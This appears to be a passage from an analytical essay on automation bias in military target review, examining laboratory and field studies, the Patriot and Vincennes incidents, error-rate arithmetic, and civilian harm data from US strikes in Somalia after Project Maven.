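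*The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, which means that each tenfold fall in frequency lowers the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Players seem to have adjusted to how often each item turned up and given little priority to the rarest ones. Suppose that one in 20 target nominations is wrong, mostly because the software has mistaken lorries for launchers. The analyst will see plenty of errors and may become good at spotting lorries. This practice may not help the analyst recognise a former barracks that now houses a clinic, if one turns up only once in 5,000 nominations.

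This also means that an average catch rate could hide failures to catch rare errors. Reviewers might catch 80 per cent of all wrong nominations but hardly any of the rarest kind. The result may not apply fully to armed forces, because players may have missed rare items partly because they hadn't learned what those items looked like, and missing one had no serious consequences. But reviewers who seldom learn about their own mistakes will also have trouble learning what rare errors look like.

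### More automation and better automation

Another group of experiments varies how much of a job the machine does. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within a stage of the job or works at a later stage, for instance by recommending an action as well as gathering information. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled data from 18 experiments to examine how the degree of automation affects people. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people then know less about the situation and recover less well when the automation fails.

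The pooled result supports only the part of Endsley's automation conundrum about adding more automation. It provides much less evidence about more reliable automation, such as a better launcher detector.

Researchers also dispute whether the result holds outside simple experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that they had not found the predicted trade-off in realistic control-room work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested for it. The predicted drop in performance appears only when automation fails, so a fair test has to compare how people cope with failures at different degrees of automation. If the failures are too mild, or are not really failures of the automation, finding no difference is weak evidence against the trade-off.

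Jamieson and Skraaning make a broader objection in their response to another critic, the researcher David Kaber. They doubt that anyone can predict performance in a reasonably complex system from experimental data, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. If they are right, the flight simulations above are a weak guide to a targeting headquarters, where people can telephone a colleague or ask for another look from a drone. But the same reasoning would make it risky to assume that a targeting headquarters works like a control room. The mammogram study is less open to this objection because it measured misses in a real workplace.

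### Skill loss and newer AI

Experiments that last a few hours can't show what happens to skill over months or years. The colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan describe, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025, is useful here because it looked at practising doctors. The drop it found, about a fifth in relative terms, was in how well the doctors searched unaided, not in how well they noticed the AI's mistakes. A target reviewer would most need to search well unaided when the software has missed something or when the reviewer wants to judge an image before looking at the label.

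Practice may also help people notice faults while the machine is running. Before Bainbridge's paper, Wickens and Kessel found that people detected a system's failures better when they controlled it by hand than when they monitored automation controlling it. The advantage may come from being involved at that moment rather than from greater skill, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the ability fades. But it suggests that occasional manual practice might not make up for passive monitoring the rest of the time.

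Recent studies of AI in medicine mostly examine whether people follow wrong advice. The review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a large language model gave them wrong answers. This finding is relevant to targeting because Maven now includes such models. But to test Bainbridge's argument, researchers would have to give people models with different error rates and see whether those people caught a smaller share of the better model's mistakes.

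*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues in which automation bias was particularly strong in ambiguous or rare cases and under time pressure. A rare case in medicine is an unusual illness, not a rare machine error, but the two can coincide because the AI may have seen few examples of the illness and the doctor may have seen none. The clinic in the former barracks may be similarly unfamiliar to targeting software and its reviewers.

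The same article describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding. Their confidence rose even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and in about a third of cases the increase was unjustified. An analyst asked by a commander "how sure are you?" may therefore express more confidence after consulting the software, even if the software led the analyst to a wrong answer.

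## Do soldiers over-trust machine target identifications?

Most of the laboratory evidence on how people check machines comes from students and doctors. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes an experiment that compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. When an AI gave wrong advice about an aircraft, the cadets followed it less than half as often as the civilians did.

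### Cadets and civilians

Each person judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or enemy, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After answering, people usually received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers told them whether this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

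The main analysis covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516), and civilians in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592).

These percentages understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because in about half of the trials the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The researchers therefore also analysed 870 trials in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. In that analysis, cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. Most of the increase comes from excluding the trials in which the AI was right, since doubling the original percentages gives 7.8 and 18 per cent.

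| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 8.3 per cent figure excludes cases where a cadet had already made the same error as the AI, so the share of AI errors that cadets caught could be lower than about 92 per cent. For example, a cadet who mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and then got the same answer from the AI, would keep the wrong answer but not count as having followed the AI. In target review, this would mean approving a wrong nomination.

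The civilians were also much worse at the task. They were right 52 per cent of the time in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so they had less reason to trust their own judgement. If both groups did as well in the timed rounds as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer in about 11 per cent of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them, and civilians in about 35 per cent. Practice scores did not predict errors in the adjusted analysis, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

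Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials across all conditions, compared with 11.6 per cent for civilians. This reluctance to change answers was a good policy in this experiment because the advice was right only half the time on a question with two possible answers, which made it worthless. Someone who ignored all of it would never have made an automation bias error. The same reluctance would do harm with software that is right 99 times in 100.

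The cadets considered how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when it had supposedly been tested extensively and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while civilians switched about equally often in both cases. The researchers interpret this as well-judged trust. But the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one, so the cadets were relying on a label that did not reflect accuracy. An officer who trusts a system because of its test record likewise depends on whoever ran the tests.

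### Did they reject good advice?

The opposite error, rejecting a machine's correct advice, is called algorithm aversion. In the experiment, it occurred in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, far above the rate of automation bias. If that is right, armed forces should worry at least as much about algorithm aversion as about automation bias.

The 45 per cent figure probably overstates aversion a great deal. Each person had five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which gives about 524 trials for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. Those totals are very close to the numbers analysed, so the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person. Someone who was right, heard the AI agree and left the answer alone would then count as having rejected correct advice. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so rejecting correct advice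 in 45 per cent of all trials would mean turning down roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, most of these people had been right from the start. The researchers accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

### How far the cadet result carries

The cadets were about 23 years old and taking an introductory course in international relations. None had worked in targeting. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

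The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools spread quickly in between. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the adjusted analysis this knowledge did not predict who made errors. Something about West Point, such as its training or the kind of people it admits, may make cadets less prone to these errors, but the experiment can't identify it.

The experiment's main limitation for target review is that wrong advice was common. Bainbridge's argument is about people who have come to expect a machine to be right, and the cadets could not have formed that expectation in ten rounds with an adviser that was wrong half the time. A test with rare errors would need far more trials. If one recommendation in 100 had been wrong, the 236 cadets would have received about 21 wrong recommendations from humans and AI combined. With one in 1,000, they would have received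 about two.

People in the experiment also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A Maven analyst usually sees the software's yellow box with the image, so may never form an independent view. Analysts might therefore follow wrong labels more often than the cadets did, even if they are just as careful.

### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because beginners often overestimate how much they understand.

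The results roughly followed this pattern. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. The fall is less certain than the rise because few people scored near the top. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Half of the advice was right, so these figures measure willingness to defer rather than error. An expert who changes fewer answers may be ignoring good advice as well as bad.

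If the pattern holds in armed forces, staff given a short introduction to a system may defer to it more than staff given none. But the differences are modest, and nobody in the survey used the same system for months, as an analyst would.

Experiments on civilians may exaggerate how readily trained soldiers defer to a machine, since the cadets did so half as often as the public. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for military personnel, because identifying aircraft is a fairly junior job and they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ.

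### Advice that people cannot check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference among civilians in two simulations of drone warfare, with 135 participants in the first and 423 in the second. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children so that they would take the task seriously.

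The robot's opinions were random, but participants did not know this. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second, which was worse than guessing. They changed their minds about firing at similar rates.

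This happened even though the robot's introduction warned people that it could be wrong. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. They were more likely to do so if they thought the robot was intelligent or were unsure of their own answer.

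Some of this deference was reasonable. People were only about 55 per cent confident to begin with, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Someone in that position who believes a partner is better at the task should often accept the partner's view. They did have one clue that something was wrong, because two good observers would agree more than half the time, and they and their partner did not.

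Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. It tested memory, because the evidence had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, while the cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. That difference may be one reason the cadets resisted wrong advice so much better, but it is probably not the only one. When Horowitz and Kahn made their aircraft task harder, partly by hiding one of the features, people switched their answers only about three percentage points more often.

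Reviewers who have only a machine's summary of an intercepted call are closer to the people in the drone simulation than to the cadets.

Advice may also be hard to judge because it leaves out something the person knows. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied how a US Navy controller might redirect a Tomahawk missile in flight towards a target that has just appeared. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike, too many for a controller to compare by hand. Software could easily rule out missiles with too little fuel or the wrong warhead, but choosing the best of the rest was harder to automate, since the controller might have heard that another target would soon appear nearby or that one missile's radio link was failing.

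Cummings and Guerlain tested paper mock-ups on 64 undergraduates. One version showed the data on each missile, and the other also marked the computer's suggestions. They concluded that more automation does not necessarily improve performance, and they kept automation to a minimum for the retargeting decision. The students chose a missile and did not have to judge whether the target was lawful, so the experiment is more relevant to the last step of targeting than to checking a nominated target.

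People may be warier when a machine advises them on what is right. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, people who received a robot's advice often doubted that it understood morality. One treated it as useful for intelligence but not for advice. None said that they had followed it blindly. Self-reports are weaker evidence than behaviour, since few people would admit to obeying a machine without thinking. But if people really are warier of moral advice, this offers limited protection in targeting, because a moral judgement about a strike depends on facts that the machine may have supplied. An officer could refuse to let software decide whether an attack is justified and still accept its identification of the building as a barracks.

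### Knowing how often the machine is wrong

People may also rely on an aid too much or too little because they don't know how accurate it is. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises experiments that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands ran for Canada's defence research agency on a device that helps infantry recognise their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a unit on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose helmet unit has failed.

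People struggled to estimate how reliable the device was. They trusted it more if they believed it was accurate, and relied on it more if they trusted it, so a mistaken belief could lead them to rely on it too much or too little. When the researchers told them its true reliability, they relied on it appropriately.

The researchers defined "appropriately" using signal detection theory, which measures people's ability to tell enemies from friends separately from their readiness to fire. The best readiness to fire depends on how many of the figures are enemies, how often the device fails, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The researchers calculated this optimum and compared it with what people did.

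When a soldier's identification device gets no reply from a figure, the chance that the figure is an enemy depends on how common enemies are. Suppose that half of 100 figures are enemies and the device fails to get a reply from one friend in five. The 50 enemies and 10 of the friends will be silent, so a silent figure has an 83 per cent chance of being an enemy. If only 10 of the 100 figures are enemies, 18 friends will be silent as well as the 10 enemies, and the chance falls to 36 per cent. The device's error rate hasn't changed, but a soldier who fired at every silent figure would now hit more friends than enemies.

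A targeting analyst would face the same difficulty if a developer reported only that a launcher detector correctly classifies 80 per cent of the vehicles it examines. The analyst couldn't tell from that figure how many of the vehicles it identifies as launchers are something else. In a town with thousands of lorries and two launchers, most of them would be lorries.

Reasonable reliance does not always improve results either. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people used software that points out possible undersea threats. They relied on it roughly as much as its usefulness warranted, but when they were alert, they detected and classified threats no better with it than without it. Tired people became more confident in their false alarms. An analyst's confidence at the end of a night shift may therefore be a poor guide to whether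 a target is real.

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misclassified the aircraft as incoming missiles, and the crews trusted the classification. Horowitz and Kahn, drawing partly on the work of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army, describe a series of human and machine failures. The failures began with an error in an automated decision aid, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made them worse.

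The Army was therefore partly responsible for the crews' trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* similarly argues that if soldiers trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because standard procedures require it, the fault lies with the senior officers who set those procedures. Testing individual soldiers for automation bias would not reveal that the procedures were the cause.

In July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had been fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew believed a hostile fighter was approaching. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

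People who expect an attack may be more likely to judge others hostile. Bryant describes another experiment, in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided which of the soldiers they met were hostile. After a briefing that warned of a threat, they judged more soldiers to be hostile but were not significantly better at recognising those who were. There was also some sign that they mistook friendly or neutral soldiers for enemies more often.

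Telling crews to trust their machines less might have saved the airmen in 2003 but would not have helped the passengers in 1988. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET that examines Army and Navy air-defence incidents, describes users' misunderstanding of what a system can and cannot do as a significant contributor to harm. Such misunderstanding could lead crews to trust a system too much or too little. A crew that knew when its system tended to be wrong could better judge when to overrule it.

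The two cases can't show which error is more common. People study disasters closely but may never hear about the times a crew rightly overruled a machine and nothing happened. Air-defence crews also have very little time to decide about something that may be about to kill them, whereas planners of a deliberate strike usually have days and are in less immediate danger.

### When distrust costs lives

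In target review, the harm from algorithm aversion depends on which correct output the reviewer rejects. If an analyst rejects a correct nomination of a launcher, the launcher survives and may fire the next day. If an officer dismisses a correct warning that a building is on the no-strike list, or that a blast would reach the flats next door, the strike may kill civilians. In the *Vincennes* disaster, the crew made the second kind of mistake by rejecting information that should have stopped them from firing.

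Making reviewers more sceptical of software in general could therefore backfire. The aim would be for them to doubt nominations but not warnings, even though both may appear on the same screen and come from the same system. Holbrook and colleagues found a slight tendency in this direction, as people were a little less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian when a robot disagreed with them.

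Frequent false alarms can also make people distrust a machine. Designers of software that looks for underwater mines set it to flag anything suspicious, because a missed mine could sink a ship. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, warn that these false alarms may reduce how much operators trust and rely on the software. If launcher detectors are set the same way, analysts could reject so many wrong nominations that they start to reject correct ones too. More accurate software would reduce that problem.

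For some tasks, it is safest for the person not to intervene. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots. The US Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn argues that putting a person in the loop can create "a false sense of security".

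But the Navy can see within seconds whether a launch has succeeded, and its pilots repeat the same manoeuvre again and again. Target reviewers get far less feedback, so an armed force has much less evidence for deciding when reviewers should defer to the machine.

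## As machine perception improves, do fewer wrong targets get through?

Better machine perception puts fewer wrong nominations in front of reviewers, but reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them. The number that get through also depends on how many nominations the machine makes:

wrong approvals = N × e × (1 − c)

N is the number of nominations, e is the share of them that are wrong, and c is the catch rate.

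### A worked example

A hypothetical headquarters uses software that makes 100 nominations a week, 10 per cent of them wrong. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so 4 get through. An upgrade then cuts the share of wrong nominations to 1 per cent. The reviewers now receive about one wrong nomination a week and catch only 20 per cent of them, so an average of 0.8 get through. Later, the headquarters uses the faster software to handle 1,000 nominations a week. At the same error and catch rates, 8 wrong ones get through each week.

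| | Nominations (N) | Share wrong (e) | Catch rate (c) | Wrong approvals | Risk per nomination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 100 | 10% | 60% | 4 | 4% |
| Better software | 100 | 1% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Better software, more nominations | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 8 | 0.8% |

With the upgrade, each nomination is one-fifth as likely to end in a wrong approval, but the number of wrong approvals has doubled. Which figure matters more depends on what the armed force would have done without the upgrade. If it would have reviewed 1,000 nominations a week with the old software, 40 wrong ones would have got through, so the upgrade prevented 32 wrong approvals a week. If it would have reviewed only 100, the upgrade led to 4 extra wrong approvals a week.

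The software in this example produces ten wrong nominations a week at the start and at the end, because the growth in nominations cancels the gain in accuracy. The number that get past reviewers rises from four to eight only because reviewers now miss 80 per cent of the errors instead of 40 per cent.

### How much can complacency undo?

If the number of nominations stays the same, there is a limit to how much damage complacency can do. Say that better perception divides the share of wrong nominations by k. The risk per nomination used to be e × (1 − c). The worst that reviewers can do now is approve everything, which makes the new risk e/k. This is higher than the old risk only if

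e/k > e × (1 − c), which simplifies to c > 1 − 1/k

For a tenfold improvement, 1 − 1/k is 90 per cent, so complacency alone can make each nomination riskier only if reviewers used to catch more than 90 per cent of errors. The reviewers in the example caught 60 per cent. Even if they now approved every nomination, the risk per nomination would fall from 4 to 1 per cent.

Complacency can do more harm when reviewers were catching most errors before the upgrade. If they caught 95 per cent, the old risk of a wrong target getting through was 0.5 per cent, and a tenfold improvement in the software increases that risk if their catch rate drops below 50 per cent. Small upgrades are also easier to undo. If an upgrade removes only a fifth of the software's errors, complacency could cancel the gain whenever reviewers had been catching more than 20 per cent. An armed force therefore takes a particular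 risk if it tells reviewers that slightly better software is much better.

In laboratory studies, people have missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but they have usually missed fewer in total. In the experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 0.3 targets per 100 displays when targets were rare, compared with 3.5 when half of the displays had one. The radiologists in the mammogram study missed about 6 cancers per 100 scans in the laboratory and about 0.3 in the clinic, where cancer was far rarer.

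The game with 78 illegal items suggests that more errors can get through when errors become rarer. If an item appeared in 1 per cent of displays and players found it 92 per cent of the time, they would miss it 8 times in 10,000 displays. If another appeared in 0.15 per cent and they found it 27 per cent of the time, they would miss it 11 times. These frequencies are the cut-off points between groups of items, so the calculation shows only that such an increase is possible. It seems most likely for errors that were already rare and that reviewers were good at catching.

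Counting wrong approvals also treats them all as equally bad. In the earlier example of a detector that improves mainly on easy cases, reviewers at first let through an average of 0.8 water tankers and 1.6 former barracks. After the upgrade, they let through 0.1 tankers and still 1.6 barracks. Wrong approvals fall by 29 per cent, from 2.4 to 1.7. But if a strike on a tanker kills 2 people and a strike on a former barracks full of families kills 50, expected deaths fall by less than 2 per cent, from 81.6 to 80.2.

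### What an approval rate can show

If f is the share of correct nominations that reviewers reject, then

approval rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − c)

The first term is the correct nominations that reviewers accept, and the second is the wrong ones they accept. Very different reviewers can have the same approval rate, as these figures for 1,000 nominations show.

| | Perfect reviewer | Poor reviewer |
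|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 12 | 2 |
| Correct nominations rejected | 0 | About 10 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 0 | 8 |
| Approval rate | 98.8% | 98.8% |

When errors are rare, the catch rate hardly affects the approval rate. If the poor reviewer started catching every error, the approval rate would fall only from 98.8 to 98.0 per cent. A rise in the approval rate after an upgrade is just as hard to interpret, because better software, less careful reviewers, or both would produce it.

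If we know what share of nominations were wrong, we can use the approval rate to limit how many errors reviewers could have caught. They cannot have caught more errors than the number of nominations they rejected, so the share of errors caught is at most (1 − approval rate)/e, where e is the share of nominations that were wrong. If 10 per cent of nominations were wrong and reviewers approved 98.8 per cent, they caught at most 12 per cent of the errors. If only 1 per cent were wrong, the same approval rate would set no useful limit, because the 1.2 per cent they rejected could include every error.

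To estimate e, auditors would have to re-examine a random sample of nominations, including approved ones, with better evidence than the reviewers had. The sample would need to be large, because an audit of 100 of the poor reviewer's approvals would have about a 44 per cent chance of finding no errors.

### Errors that better perception leaves behind

Better perception reduces mislabelling much more than it reduces errors about status, such as nominating a barracks that the army has left.

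Suppose 10 in 100 nominations are wrong. In 7 of them the software has mislabelled the object, and in the other 3 the label is right but the information about the object's status is out of date. If the software makes a tenth as many labelling errors, 0.7 of those and the 3 status errors remain, so the total falls to 3.7, a reduction by a factor of only 2.7. Perfect labelling would still leave 3 errors, a reduction by a factor of 3.3. By the formula above, complacency could cancel out the benefit of perfect labelling if reviewers previously caught more than 70 per cent of all errors.

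As with the tankers and barracks, the catch rate would fall even if reviewers worked as before. If they catch 80 per cent of the mislabelled objects and none of the outdated ones, perfect labelling would cut their catch rate from 56 per cent to zero. An inspector might accuse them of carelessness, even though the number of wrong nominations getting through would have fallen from 4.4 to 3.

Three reviewers who each independently catch 60 per cent of errors would together catch 94 per cent. But they will all make the same mistake if they check a building against the old map that the software used.

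The error may then feed back into the software. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs the part of Maven that analyses imagery, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists more analyst feedback to the models as an aim. This feedback should help when analysts correct a wrong label, but if they approve one and it becomes training data, the software could become more likely to repeat the error.

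Better perception can help identify targets whose status is outdated if an armed force uses it to recheck places already on the target list as well as to look for new targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a new wall separated the school in Minab from a Revolutionary Guard compound some time between 2013 and 2016. Software that compares old and new images could flag such a wall.

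Longer footage may also reveal more than a sharper image. A clearer image of the vehicle at Barisha would probably not have shown that the men inside were farm labourers, but footage of them leaving the olive press might have.

### How accurate is the software?

Early versions of Maven often performed badly. According to *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, the first models correctly detected less than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, says that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30 per cent rate in the Philippines, where the software had to pick out people against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

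Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, according to The Kyiv Independent. Maven's figure fell to 30 per cent in snow. These numbers, though still quoted, are a poor guide to software that developers have kept retraining for more than two years.

Newer claims are more favourable but less precise. NGA says it has improved Maven's models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no figures. MeriTalk reports that NGA has also set formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them in Maven. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point says that algorithms can outdo people at identifying objects at scale, but not necessarily in accuracy. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that the public cannot judge the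 technology without concrete examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable.

Even a current accuracy figure might not give the value of e, because e also depends on how common real targets are. Users can also choose how certain a detector must be before it makes a nomination. An old detector might find 90 launchers and make 10 wrong nominations, while a better one might find the same 90 with only 1 wrong nomination. If users required less certainty from the better detector, it might find 180 launchers and make 20 wrong nominations. The value of e would still be 10 per cent, but the number of wrong nominations would have doubled.

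At sea, real targets may make up a larger share of the objects a detector scans. Manson says that people planning for a war in the Pacific expect to tolerate more algorithmic error at sea than in a city. They argue that commercial ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, so almost anything the software detected there would be an enemy vessel. If they are right, even a mediocre detector could have a low e there.

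### Newer tests of machine vision

Public tests of general-purpose AI models provide more recent but indirect evidence about machine vision. Manson says that the large language models in Maven speed up decisions but do not find targets in images. Specialised detectors do that, and they may have different weaknesses.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on text.

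The questions came from types of task that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so these percentages don't show how often models fail on ordinary images. The gap between answering correctly once and doing so consistently is more relevant. A detector might recognise a launcher in one image and label it a lorry in the next, after the shadow has moved. An analyst would have good reason to look harder only if they happened to see both labels.

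Other tests found weaknesses in tasks that people do easily. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions on skills such as reading text and tracking objects, found consistent failures among current models. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported results for six models on 85 tasks that required looking around an image step by step, for instance to count separate regions. The best model solved 10.6 per cent of the tasks, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Developers have since released stronger models, but the result shows how uneven machine vision could still be in mid-2026.

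Larger models may not fix every weakness. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to the results of five series of models to estimate how much error would remain if model size and the detail of image processing increased without limit. For 72 per cent of the perception curves, the estimated error fell to almost nothing. For a fifth of the curves, it stayed at 20 per cent or more. These estimates are extrapolations for whole groups of questions, and a new design might do better. But if targeting software improves in a similar way, its average error rate could fall a great deal while some kinds of scene remain difficult.

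### When the machine sees better than the reviewer

As the machine improves, a reviewer's disagreement with it becomes weaker evidence that the machine is wrong. Suppose a reviewer judges whether each vehicle is a tank and is right 84 per cent of the time, the figure for soldiers identifying tanks. If the machine is right 60 per cent of the time and the two err independently, the machine is wrong in 78 per cent of their disagreements. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, it is wrong in only 5 per cent of them.

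With the better machine, a reviewer who rejected every nomination they disagreed with would reject about 19 correct ones for each wrong one. Commanders would probably not tolerate that for long, and reviewers would learn to defer to the machine. It would make more sense for a reviewer who disagrees to seek another image or a second source than to reject the nomination at once. If a second look takes little time and effort, it is worth doing 20 times to prevent one wrongful strike.

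A reviewer who has information that isn't in the image can still be very useful. Someone who knows the town may be worse than the machine at recognising vehicles but know that a particular yard belongs to a school bus company. As perception improves, a second opinion on the same image therefore becomes less useful compared with such information.

### Civilian harm after Maven reached Somalia

None of the public sources gives both e and c for a real war, so researchers have to rely on cruder measures, such as civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examines US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the main figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

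| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths were due to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

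Other changes could explain both increases. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. These changes would probably increase both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without AI. Because the changes came before Maven, the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules, so the comparison does not separate the old rules from the new ones.

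It is also unclear how much the forces in Somalia used Maven at first. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says the first algorithms there assessed each frame of video separately, so their markings flickered on and off. The algorithms also picked up everything, and analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using them. The Maven team then sent someone to work with the analysts and adjust the software, which eventually spotted a person hiding in bushes whom nobody had seen. Manson says the technology remained "extremely shonky" for years. So although Maven arrived in December 2017, some of the later strikes probably involved little or no help from it.

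The death counts are also uncertain, though probably closer to the truth than the official ones. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that in February 2020 Airwars estimated US strikes had killed 71 to 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while the US military acknowledged two deaths. The new study's minimum is 104 for four years alone, so Airwars has presumably found more evidence or changed which reports it counts.

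The death count depends heavily on which reports are included. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 deaths in incidents that the US military has confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. It lists another 89 to 98 from single sources, and 53 to 122 where responsibility is disputed. If journalists and local monitors paid more attention to Somalia as strikes increased, they may also have recorded a larger share of the deaths.

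Even a perfect count of civilian deaths would not measure how many targets were wrongly nominated, because a strike on a correctly identified fighter can also kill a neighbour, and a strike on a wrongly identified vehicle can miss. Deaths per strike also depend on the weapon, the time of day and the number of people nearby.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, since any benefit was too small to show up in the totals. But Maven may still have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused many more, and the figures can't show that Maven caused any deaths. They are also weak evidence of what good machine perception would do, because the software in Somalia was poor.

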